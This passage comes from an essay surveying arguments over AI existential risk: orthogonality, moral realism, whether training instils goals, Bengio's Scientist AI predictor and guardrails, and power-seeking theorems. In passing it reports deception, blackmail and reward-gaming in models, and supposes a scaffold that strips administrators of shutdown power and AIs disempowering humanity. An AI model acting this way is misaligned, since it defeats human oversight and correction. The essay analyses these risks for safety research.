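A series of sensible changes can even turn a goal into its opposite. In another of their examples, an AI that wants paper clips and one that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of valuing both equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paper clips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose fighting would leave the two allies with 100 paper clips and 100 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave them with 300 thumbtacks and no paper clips. Giving in is better by their shared goal, so the AI that once wanted only paper clips ends up hating them. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that no later change would be bad for paper clips, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

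Miller and colleagues also consider competition so fierce that an AI falling slightly behind its rivals will not survive. If AIs gain more resources by giving more weight to beating other AIs, the survivors will give hardly any weight to anything else, including their original goals. They might all end up with almost the same goal, unless they can agree to limit the competition.

In all these cases an AI's intelligence affects its goals, because a more intelligent AI will usually understand such bargaining better. The cases therefore count against the claim that every pairing of intelligence and goal could last in every environment, but not against the claim that every pairing could last in some environment.

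They are also little comfort for people. The AI changes its goal because other agents can help or hurt it, and it need not consider whether the goal is good. According to Miller and colleagues, the pressure disappears when the AI is by far the most powerful agent around, which is when people would most want it to reconsider its goal.

### Moral truth and moral motivation

Müller and Cannon's machine would need a standard for judging goals that does not come from the goal it already has. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, could supply one. If it is objectively wrong to turn people into paper clips, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover this much as it might discover a theorem.

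Häggström points out that, besides moral realism being true, the machine must be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it must compel the machine to act on it. Philosophers call this link between moral judgement and motivation internalism. He calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and concedes that if they all held, most of his argument would fail. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them, and an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the paper adds that moral agents can break moral rules, so we would still need a reason to think that the AI would keep them.

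To conclude that we are safe, we would also have to assume that the true morality favours human survival. Häggström recalls Bostrom's worry about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. If it were true, a fully moral AI might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested leaving people the Milky Way and using the other galaxies for pleasure. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they do not advocate it and add that it might happen without harming anyone.

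If we generously assume that each of the three parts of the Tall Order has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the parts before it, and that there is then an 80 per cent chance that the true morality favours our survival, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. That chance would greatly reduce the risk but not remove it. Häggström, who is sceptical of the Tall Order, puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at very roughly 10 per cent.

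Defenders of the risk argument have to assume that some part of the Tall Order fails, at least for some machines that people could build. Müller and Cannon suggest that these defenders may also have to hold that no goal is better than any other. In that case, they argue, someone who calls extinction a "risk" is only reporting their own ethics and can't even discuss the matter with a person who welcomes it. Häggström, who doubts moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. Arbital adds that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist and is compatible with some goals being better than others.

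Müller and Cannon also consider whether a machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it. They accept that this could repair the risk argument, but they ask whether moral insight without motivation is possible and think anyone who makes the repair must defend it.

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) offers such a defence. He grants the strongest kind of internalism, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without some motivation to do it. He then considers amoralists, people who can explain morality perfectly well but are unmoved by it. Even a professor of ethics could be one. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist but say that they are not making genuine moral judgements. When amoralists call something wrong, they may mean only that other people call it wrong.

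An internalist can describe a machine in the same way. If it says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paper clips, internalism implies only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Dung remarks that this is not comforting. Arbital similarly describes a paper-clip maker that can predict very accurately what people will say about right and wrong. Even if we deny that it truly understands morality, it will be no worse at planning.

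Dung also reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who favoured both must be between 7 and 41 per cent. It would be 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so it is probably lower. A guarantee of safety that depends on both views therefore needs a combination that most specialists do not accept, although their opinion does not settle whether it is correct.

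### Does moral thinking come with intelligence?

According to Dung, the moral philosopher Peter Railton proposes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to remove moral responsiveness from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, because such a system could turn out immoral, but most systems that became superintelligent might be moral by default.

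Dung replies that this confuses moral ability with moral goals. A superintelligent AI might answer moral questions better than anyone else and still care only about paper clips. It would use its moral knowledge to make more of them, for example by writing a moving essay on kindness to win people's trust.

This reply works against anyone who infers good goals from moral knowledge alone. It is not enough to answer Railton, because the word "responsive" could cover what a system does as well as what it knows. If people learn what hurts others partly by coming to care about it, then ability and motive develop together, at least in people. Whether they also develop together in machines depends on how machines learn, which can't be determined from Dung's distinction.

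*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on current language models' consistently high moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. This suggests that moral understanding can improve conduct, perhaps because engineers also train the models to behave well. But understanding does not reliably lead to good conduct, since some models call an act harmful when asked about it and do it anyway when it helps with a task.

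*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on broader grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, intelligence involves values from the start, and the paper considers the paper-clip story highly unrealistic. The argument is plausible for animals. It gives reason to expect that a machine's values will shape what it learns, but not that those values will match ours.

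Dung has to explain why people revise their goals if superintelligent machines would not. He first suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is doubtful, because a hunger striker still feels the drive to eat but now cares more about something else, and it is hard to see why only the drive should count as a final goal.

His other answer is that machines may get their goals separately from their intelligence. With reinforcement learning, engineers can train a sophisticated system to maximise something as trivial as a video-game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect rewards by moving in circles endlessly instead of finishing the game, and their skill did not correct this.

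The agent that collected useless keys shows that a system may learn a goal other than the one its reward suggests, so Dung is wrong to treat the reward as the system's final goal. But that agent still moved skilfully through mazes while pursuing something pointless, which supports his broader claim. He acknowledges an open question about systems with much wider abilities. Perhaps only some rewards can teach a system to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks, and those rewards might favour some goals over others.

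### How much of the objection survives

The charge of equivocation fails because we can use "intelligence" in both premises to mean skill at achieving goals in the full range of real situations, including those that involve money, machines and people. A system with enough of this skill could escape human control, and the definition doesn't restrict its final goal, so the argument is valid. Müller and Cannon would say that such broad skill includes the ability to reflect on goals, and Häggström agrees. But a system with this ability might not use it, and if it did, it need not reach any particular conclusion. Müller and Cannon also allow that there may be a continuum of kinds of intelligence between the strictly instrumental and the fully reflective, and that engineers might be able to build something in the middle, which would be enough for the risk argument.

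They are right, however, that the second premise needs more support than its defenders often give it. If intelligence is defined as skill at reaching given goals, it can almost trivially serve any goal. But this definition does not show that engineers could build something with the full range of human abilities that counted sand forever and never lost interest. Häggström's mechanism makes this believable for a machine with a single, precise goal, but a trained network may be more like a person, with several conflicting aims and no final ranking among them.

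Reflection could lead such a system to change its goals. Bostrom mentions that people may change some of their final goals to make them more consistent, and in *The Obliqueness Thesis* Taylor argues that high intelligence tends to push values towards consistency, partly because inconsistent preferences can lead to losses. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. Three swaps leave it with the fruit it started with and three pence less. A system intelligent enough to notice this has a reason to change one of its preferences, but changing any of the three would stop the losses.

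A system that cares about both profit and its customers' welfare could make its goals consistent by deciding that profit matters only when customers benefit, or that customers matter only when they are profitable. The outcome will depend largely on how strong each concern was at first and on the system's other values. Reflection may help a system that cares a lot about people notice that its task is doing harm, but a system that cares about them only slightly may drop that concern to resolve the conflict.

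Reflection could even make a well-behaved system worse. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that we should distrust our moral beliefs because evolution shaped them. Philosophers who make these arguments often recommend drastic changes to human values. An AI that started with human values might abandon them if it found such an argument convincing, which is what Müller and Cannon say a general intelligence can do. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant weight to the possibility that only some goals can survive reflection in powerful systems, and that goals friendly to people may not be among them.

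The ability to reflect therefore does not by itself make it likely that an AI will come to favor human interests. The outcome depends on the standards the AI uses when it reflects, which designers can influence. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the useful idea of asking how many goals an AI could settle on after it has finished revising them. The orthogonality thesis suggests that there are a great many, and the Tall Order that there is only one. If the number is in between, designers would have less freedom than Bostrom supposes. They would have to work out which of the possible final goals are compatible with human interests, then start the AI with values close enough to one of those goals that reflection would lead it there.

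## Whether a system can become capable without acquiring goals

An AI can keep or revise a goal only if it has one. Today's large models get their goals, if they have any, from the same training that gives them their skills. Some writers think nobody could train a highly capable system without also giving it goals of some kind. Others think a system could know almost everything worth knowing without having any goals.

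### Training for success on hard tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that as training makes an AI more capable, it also leads the AI to have goals, or to "want" things. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that an AI wants something in this sense if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings about them.

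Another page of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, compares medical tasks of increasing difficulty. If a simple drug would cure Alzheimer's disease, an AI might find it using only good intuitions about drugs. Curing ageing, according to the page, would take a system that works out what it needs to know, runs its own experiments and persists when they fail. Companies want AI that can solve such problems, so they will train for success, and this training will make the systems more driven.

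Training that rewards success favours persistence far more strongly when tasks are long. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. A system that gives up at the first problem has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance of finishing, or about 1 in 200. A system that finds a way round 95 per cent of its problems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of failing at each step, so its chance of finishing is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. On a one-step task, the two would succeed 90 and 99.5 per cent of the time.

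This leaves open what the system will persist in. An earlier essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that a system can do well on a training target without wanting that target. Like Langosco and colleagues, it points to human evolution, which favoured reproduction but made people want things such as good meals and admiring friends. Yudkowsky and Soares add that these wants served reproduction only until people became clever enough to invent birth control. The agent that collected useless keys may be a small example of the same thing.

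A commenter on the essay objected that a system may be good at identifying which action would produce the most X without having X as a goal. The same skill may let it answer questions about Y just as well. Similarly, a travel agent can plan the cheapest trip to Oslo without wanting to go there.

The essay calls its point "almost tautological", and under this definition of wanting it nearly is. Any system that completes a long project despite many obstacles has behaved as though it wanted to finish. But a builder who overcomes every obstacle to finishing your kitchen will usually stop when the kitchen is done, or earlier if you tell him to. To be dangerous, an AI would need a want that outlasts its task or that it pursues against its user's wishes, and success on long tasks requires neither.

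Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers can train for one kind of persistence without the other. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* they say that AI companies have retrained lazy models to push harder, and that the tendency to do useful work is difficult to separate from the tendency to persevere. Engineers could still teach the system to stop in training by including many tasks that the user calls off halfway and rewarding it for stopping. Whether it would also stop when much more was at stake depends on how training generalises, which the 50-step calculation can't show.

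### Motives learned from human writing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that training a model is more like growing something than building it. He says this is why companies have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in models they meant to be obedient. He first uses this argument to reject the view, which he understands LeCun to hold, that models will simply do what their trainers ask, so that fearing them is like fearing that a robot vacuum cleaner will murder someone.

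Amodei also rejects the claim that training inevitably produces a desire for power. On this view, a model that learns to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs will find that power helps with all of them, and will generalise the lesson. It might then seek power out of habit, or work out in each new task that power would be useful. Amodei does not deny that the incentive exists, but he objects to people treating "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof of what a model will learn from millions of training environments.

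Amodei's own account begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing. To predict what a character in a novel will say next, it helps to represent what the character wants. Amodei thinks models acquire a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", at this stage, and that later training mostly selects among them instead of installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about its work. An honest accountant works without weighing whether fraud is worth the risk, and a model with similar habits might never consider whether power would help.

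Pinker accused people who fear AI of projecting human psychology onto machines. If Amodei is right, AI models do have some of that psychology, because they acquired it from the human-written text they were trained on.

This is only partly reassuring. Amodei points out that the training text includes many stories in which AIs rebel, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves extinction for its treatment of animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate everyone else. It might even be power-hungry as some people are, because it enjoys the role of evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind could achieve. Amodei thinks misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but he expects models to develop many strange behaviours and sees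 a real risk that some will be both persistent and destructive.

Critics replied, much as Russell had to Pinker, that a system with many motives can be as dangerous as a system with one. Suppose a system values paper clips, staples and sculptures, and maximises their total value. More paper clips add no value once they take up 1 per cent of the resources it can reach, and more staples add none once they take up 4 per cent, but more sculptures always add value. The system will put the other 95 per cent into sculptures, leaving nothing for people, and will look almost as single-minded as the paper-clip maker.

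The example assumes that the system adds up its motives and pursues the total without limit, which people seldom do. Some of the critics expect machines to do this more as they improve. They think psychological complexity helps present models cope with limited abilities, and that it will disappear as those limits do. They point out that people who become very good at something tend to play to win. Chess grandmasters do play to win at chess, but their skill has not turned the rest of their lives into a means of winning.

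Another reply was that an AI that does not tend to seek power will not be capable enough for the most ambitious tasks, and that someone else could then build a stronger, power-seeking one. A defender of Amodei's position imagined a programming agent that understands how taking over the world might help it finish some software, but does not try to, because training has shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code will exist. This is a good answer to the claim that capable systems must seek power. It does not answer the worry that a competitor could build a power-seeking system, but that worry is about what people will choose to build.

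Researchers also disagree about whether the motives will be humanlike. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the fear that machine learning will instead produce strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn reward in training. Both accounts could be partly true of the same model, since it learns from human text first and from rewards later. The human text presumably matters less as companies devote more of the training to earning rewards on long tasks.

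### Values without a drive to survive

Francis Heylighen agrees that language models absorb human values from text, but draws a much more comforting conclusion. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, he starts from the fact that a living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die, so evolution gave animals internal tests that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Even its eyesight picks out food and danger and ignores most of the background.

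Nothing comparable shaped a language model. If a data centre loses power, the model stops, and the staff restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that AI has "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, and so no urge of its own to survive or dominate. He still thinks that a model acquires its knowledge and its values together. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will condemn the killing, because that is what people write. If someone asks it to design the most productive paper-clip factory possible, he says, it will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

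Heylighen also argues that intelligence requires values, because an agent needs them to judge what is relevant. A chess game with 60 turns and about 30 possible moves at each has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far more complicated, so an agent that tried to examine everything neutrally before applying its goal would never finish. He thinks a machine devoted only to paper clips would have this problem, since it could not list all the possible obstacles to its plan, such as termites, rust and sunspots.

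But Stockfish does not examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either. It uses rough scores to decide which positions to examine, and all of those scores serve one goal, winning. An agent can therefore ignore nearly everything and still have one overriding goal. It also does not have to remove every possible obstacle, since Russell's coffee robot needs to notice only one, the person by the off switch.

The paper gives good reason not to assume that systems that did not evolve have an inborn urge to survive. But Omohundro's argument never relied on such an urge, because a user's goal can give a system a reason to keep running. Heylighen answers that a model chooses each step because it is plausible by ordinary human standards, not because it leads to the goal. That describes a model that only imitates text, but reinforcement learning also rewards steps that work, including steps that no decent author would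 have suggested. The training text also contains many plans for murder and for overthrowing governments, in crime novels and histories, though Heylighen considers this highly unlikely.

### A predictor that prefers no outcome

Heylighen says that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice, but Yoshua Bengio is trying to separate them through Scientist AI, a research programme that led him to found LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio said that, accidents aside, an AI can do serious harm only if it has both capability and intention. He expects capability to keep growing, so he wants to remove the intention. He compares his proposed system to the laws of physics, which determine what will happen but do not favour any result, and to a theoretical scientist who explains data without planning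 experiments.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed Scientist AI, divides agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and the ability to act in the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the ability to act and eliminate the goals. It would only estimate probabilities, and because it should always give its best estimate, it could not choose what to say.

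Such a system could still be very capable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject the idea that prediction is harmless, explain why in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*. If an interview records a physics professor's answer to a new question, a system that can predict the answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

The most detailed account comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor takes a statement *y* and some context *x*, and produces an estimate *Q* of how probable the statement is in the light of a fixed collection of evidence, *D*:

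$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D)$$

The right-hand side is called a posterior probability. It depends on the evidence and on how plausible each possibility was beforehand. Two people who agree about both must arrive at the same number, even if one hopes that *y* is true and the other dreads it. The ideal Predictor is disinterested in this sense.

### Marking facts apart from claims

Most of the available evidence is human writing, in which people boast, plead, threaten and lie. A model that learns to continue such writing may learn to do the same. To prevent this, Bengio proposes labeling the data before training. A proof or a direct measurement would be entered as a fact, and almost everything else as a record that someone said it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe, where the data would record as fact only that the company said so on a certain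 date.

"The product is safe" then becomes a separate hypothesis that might explain the company's statement, and the training forces the Predictor to give it a probability. Suppose 70 per cent of similar products are safe, and that companies call a product safe 95 per cent of the time when it is and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't. The probability that this one is safe is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.73$$

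The company's statement that its product is safe raises the probability that it is safe only from 70 to 73 per cent, because companies say much the same thing whether or not their products are safe. A system that imitated companies would call products safe about 90 per cent of the time.

The same labelling is meant to prevent the Predictor from acquiring human motives in the way Amodei thinks models do. If a story contains an AI that begs its owner not to switch it off, the Predictor learns that somebody wrote those words and has to explain why, without practising begging itself.

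Much depends on whether the labelling works. Bengio and colleagues list what it must achieve but do not supply a finished method. They also assume that if the Predictor learns to judge what is true, partly from proofs and measurements, it will keep doing so on subjects where verified facts are scarce, though they acknowledge that this needs testing. Bengio said in his talk that he could not completely rule out that "X is true" would come to mean something else inside the system.

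### Keeping accuracy from becoming a motive

Even the goal of predicting accurately could be dangerous. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes a formal case in which an agent predicts its target perfectly because it overwrites the target first, much as someone could win a bet that a light will be on at midnight by turning it on. If engineers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it would have a reason to change the world to match them.

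Scientist AI's designers therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after people use the predictions. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody may choose between two versions by comparing their results in the world. Engineers can record later events, but may use them as evidence only to train a future version.

A further difficulty is that some forecasts affect their own accuracy. Suppose people ask a system how likely a bank is to fail. If the system announces 5 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5 per cent. If it announces 95 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 95 per cent. Both answers are accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a surrounding program, which they call the scaffold. It must follow explicit rules, which might include preferring the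 answer that does less harm. These rules depend on somebody's values, but people can inspect them.

Training might still produce a Predictor with hidden goals by accident. Bengio argues that this is unlikely, using an analogy with Go. If only about one move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns, a player who moves at random has a chance of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of making good moves throughout. He thinks predictors that mislead people in pursuit of a difficult goal are similarly rare. To advance a harmful plan, such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly, and all its false answers would have to fit together.

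The 2026 paper turns this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that score equally well in training, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion instead, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

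Winning at Go is just as rare among random players, yet engineers regularly train programs to do it. Bengio would reply that they do so by rewarding wins, and that his design gives no such reward. He and his colleagues expect *C* to be small because training that never rewards Predictors for their effects on the world does not directly favour the dangerous ones among those that score equally well. But a network can also acquire a goal that nobody rewarded. If training tended to reach good scores by producing goal-directed machinery, *C* could still be large. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that a hidden goal-seeker's misleading answers would reduce accuracy, and that any open scheming would show up in the system's written explanations. They have not measured *C*, and they accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

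### Using predictions to choose actions

A system that only answers questions leaves any action to people or other systems. Bengio wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. Suppose an agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates that the chance of a serious failure is 1 in 1,000 without the patch and 3 in 1,000 with it, so installing it would triple the risk. If the operators allow at most a doubling, the guardrail blocks the patch.

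The scaffold could also use the Predictor to choose plans, which would reintroduce goals. Suppose the scaffold's job is to keep a website running. The Predictor gives ordinary maintenance a 90 per cent chance of success, or 97 per cent if the scaffold first takes away the administrators' power to shut the site down. The Predictor has no preference between these plans, but a scaffold that always picks the plan with the higher chance will pick the second. The whole system now has beliefs, a goal and a rule for choosing, so it is an agent even though the Predictor is not.

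The guardrail would stop this only if somebody had counted the administrators' loss of control as a harm. Bengio says that people should decide such limits, preferably through democracy. The guarantee in his 2026 paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. The separation still has an advantage, because people can read the goal in the scaffold's code and ask a component that isn't pursuing the plan's goal how the plan would affect them. When a single trained network both makes the plan and describes it, people have to rely on the planner's own description.

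LeCun objected in February 2026 that no system does anything useful without an objective. He favours what he calls objective-driven AI, which uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and chooses the actions that best satisfy objectives its designers wrote, including some that act as guardrails.

Bengio's approach answers Pinker by distinguishing a system's training objective from an objective about which events should happen. The Predictor has only the first, which is to bring its estimates close to the correct probabilities. Pinker's thermostat acts to bring a room to 20 degrees. A manufacturer may calibrate a thermometer just as carefully, but the thermometer is useful without doing anything to warm the room.

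LeCun is right that anything that acts needs goals, and Bengio agrees that this would include an agent built around the Predictor. Their designs are more alike than their dispute suggests, since both would separate a model of the world from the goals that guide action, and would write the goals and limits explicitly. LeCun trusts designers to write good enough objectives, whereas Bengio also wants a disinterested component to check each action. Russell's warning about incomplete objectives applies to both designs, because a guardrail can check only for harms that people have specified.

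### Earlier proposals for tools and services

People hoped to get the benefits of AI without building agents before either design existed. According to *Tool AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, agreed that general-purpose agents would be dangerous but thought people could do without them. He pointed to Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky replied that tools would be hard to specify and make safe for similar reasons, and that few leading researchers were proposing to build them.

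*Tools want to become agents* adds that for many goals, the best plan a tool could offer is for people to turn it into an agent. People who always followed the tool's advice would already have turned it into one indirectly. The argument applies to a tool that ranks every possible plan by how well the plan achieves some goal in the world. Google Maps ranks only routes, so it will never recommend that people turn it into an agent.

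Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, later proposed that many separate AI services, each with a limited task, could provide very advanced abilities without a single agent that has plans of its own. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, a November 2025 essay, argues much as Pinker does that the minds people know are products of evolution, so they expect a powerful AI to be a single agent that looks after itself.

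The most successful objection to these proposals has been that users will want agents. Karnofsky later made this objection himself. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he describes an assistant that is told to get a great television at a great price and finds unexpected ways to do it, such as negotiating with the seller. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* notes that by 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI were promoting agents because customers and investors were keen on them. Checking a tool's advice is also slow. If a system makes 1,000 decisions in an hour and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the review takes more than eight hours.

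This objection has proved correct about the market, which gives people a strong reason to connect capable systems to goals. But that doesn't show that the systems needed goals to become capable.

### Is a goal needed for knowing, or only for acting?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that knowing requires goals. They say in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?* that an AI trained only to predict would probably come to steer eventually. To predict a complicated world, it would have to steer its own attention to the parts of a problem that matter most. It might also need to act, as a scientist does when designing and running an experiment. They expect such an AI to end up pursuing strange goals of its own besides prediction.

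The point about attention is weak, because a chess program steers its search towards promising moves without acquiring any goals beyond the board. A similar reply applies to Heylighen's claim that an intelligent system needs a sense of relevance. A predictor can identify which evidence bears on a question without favouring any particular answer.

The point about experiments is stronger. Existing records may not contain the information needed to tell whether a drug slows ageing. Someone has to choose a trial, pay for it, and try something else if it fails. Bengio's idealised scientist does none of this, and his 2026 paper puts any agency the system requires, "e.g., for creative thought", in the scaffold. He therefore accepts that a system that makes discoveries may need goals somewhere, but denies that they have to arise inside the trained network without anyone choosing them.

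A system can probably know a great deal without having goals, but no system will cure ageing unless somebody or something keeps pursuing a cure. The remaining disagreement is over whether people and readable code can provide that persistence as well as training can. Pursuing goals through a scaffold may be too clumsy for work in which the plan changes every few minutes. If so, the most capable systems will be those that learned persistence in training, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

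Researchers could test this by building both kinds of system with the same data and computing power and giving them the same long projects. If the Predictor and its scaffold finished nearly as many as the other system, companies could have most of the capability without the unchosen goals. If they fell far behind, or caught up only after engineers began to reward the Predictor for results, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Bengio and colleagues have so far published requirements and a theorem for such a system, but nobody can run the comparison until one is built.

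## Whether the usefulness of power shows that AI systems will pursue it

Suppose that capable AI systems do have goals, whether training produces the goals or engineers write them into a scaffold. Power would help with most goals, but a system might still not think it worth the price. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

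1. Usefulness: power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
3. Catastrophic pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom goes from the usefulness of power to its pursuit with only the word "implying". Thorstad thinks this step needs an argument, and that the further claim that the pursuit would be catastrophic needs one too.

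### Why a useful thing may not be worth pursuing

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. If the stolen money were worth 50 to him and the wrong he would do counted 200 against it, he would not rob the bank, though the money would be just as useful. We have to know what else an agent values and what it would have to give up before we can conclude that it will pursue something useful.

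Whether an agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree depends on how much power it wants. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to be paid every month, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most of us find the idea unappealing. An AI might likewise ask for a larger computing budget and want no more power than that.

Thorstad describes two kinds of flawed values that could lead an AI to disempower humanity. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each paper clip as a gain of 0.001. It would accept that loss in exchange for more than a million extra paper clips. An AI that slightly overvalued people's drinking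 green tea would also have a flawed goal, but that flaw would hardly make it dangerous.

Thorstad adds that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to showing flaws this serious. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agent that hoarded useless keys presumably gave no weight to human control, which nothing in its mazes represented. It was harmless because all it could do was walk around a maze. His better point is that systems trained on a vast range of human writing have had far more opportunity to learn what else matters.

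### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument that AI systems will seek power with a proof. In the best-known attempt, Turner and colleagues wanted to show that the tendency comes from the structure of an agent's environment, whereas Pinker and LeCun suspected that people who expect it are reading human psychology into machines.

The model is a Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning and resembles a board game for one player. The board has a finite number of positions, called states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action alone determine how likely each possible next state is. The agent collects a state's reward at every step it spends there, and a discount factor *γ* reduces the value of later rewards. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns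 the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

In their main example, the agent starts at a crossroads. One action leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Going right leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in either forever. Going left leads to another two-state room, but there the agent can stay in only one of the states and can visit the other only by going back and forth.

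In full, their measure of the power that a state *s* gives the agent is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is a reward function, which represents a goal, and *V\** is the most reward the agent can get from *s* under that goal. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent gets it whatever it does. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over a range of possible goals, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

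An agent in the shutdown state earns that state's reward, *r*, at every step, for a discounted total of *r*/(1 − *γ*). Subtracting the first *r* leaves *γr*/(1 − *γ*), and multiplying by (1 − *γ*)/*γ* leaves *r*. With random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown therefore has a power of 1/2, and a state in the right-hand room, which offers two places to stay, has a power of 2/3. In the left-hand room, the state where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.59 when *γ* is 0.9, because the agent can collect the other state's reward only every second step.

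These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal we considered were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power of all. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a meaning for "most goals" that didn't rest on one choice of average. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. An action *a* does at least as well as an action *b* for most reward functions if, for every *R*,

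$$\#\{R' \text{ in the orbit of } R : a \text{ beats } b\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \text{ in the orbit of } R : b \text{ beats } a\}$$

In effect, every arrangement of the rewards gets one vote.

Their first main result applies when everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart among the things it could do after going right. Under certain conditions, going right then leads to at least as much power for most reward functions, and is optimal at least as often as going left. The proof takes any arrangement of rewards that makes left better and swaps the rewards in the left-hand room with those of their counterparts on the right, which makes right better. Each arrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left.

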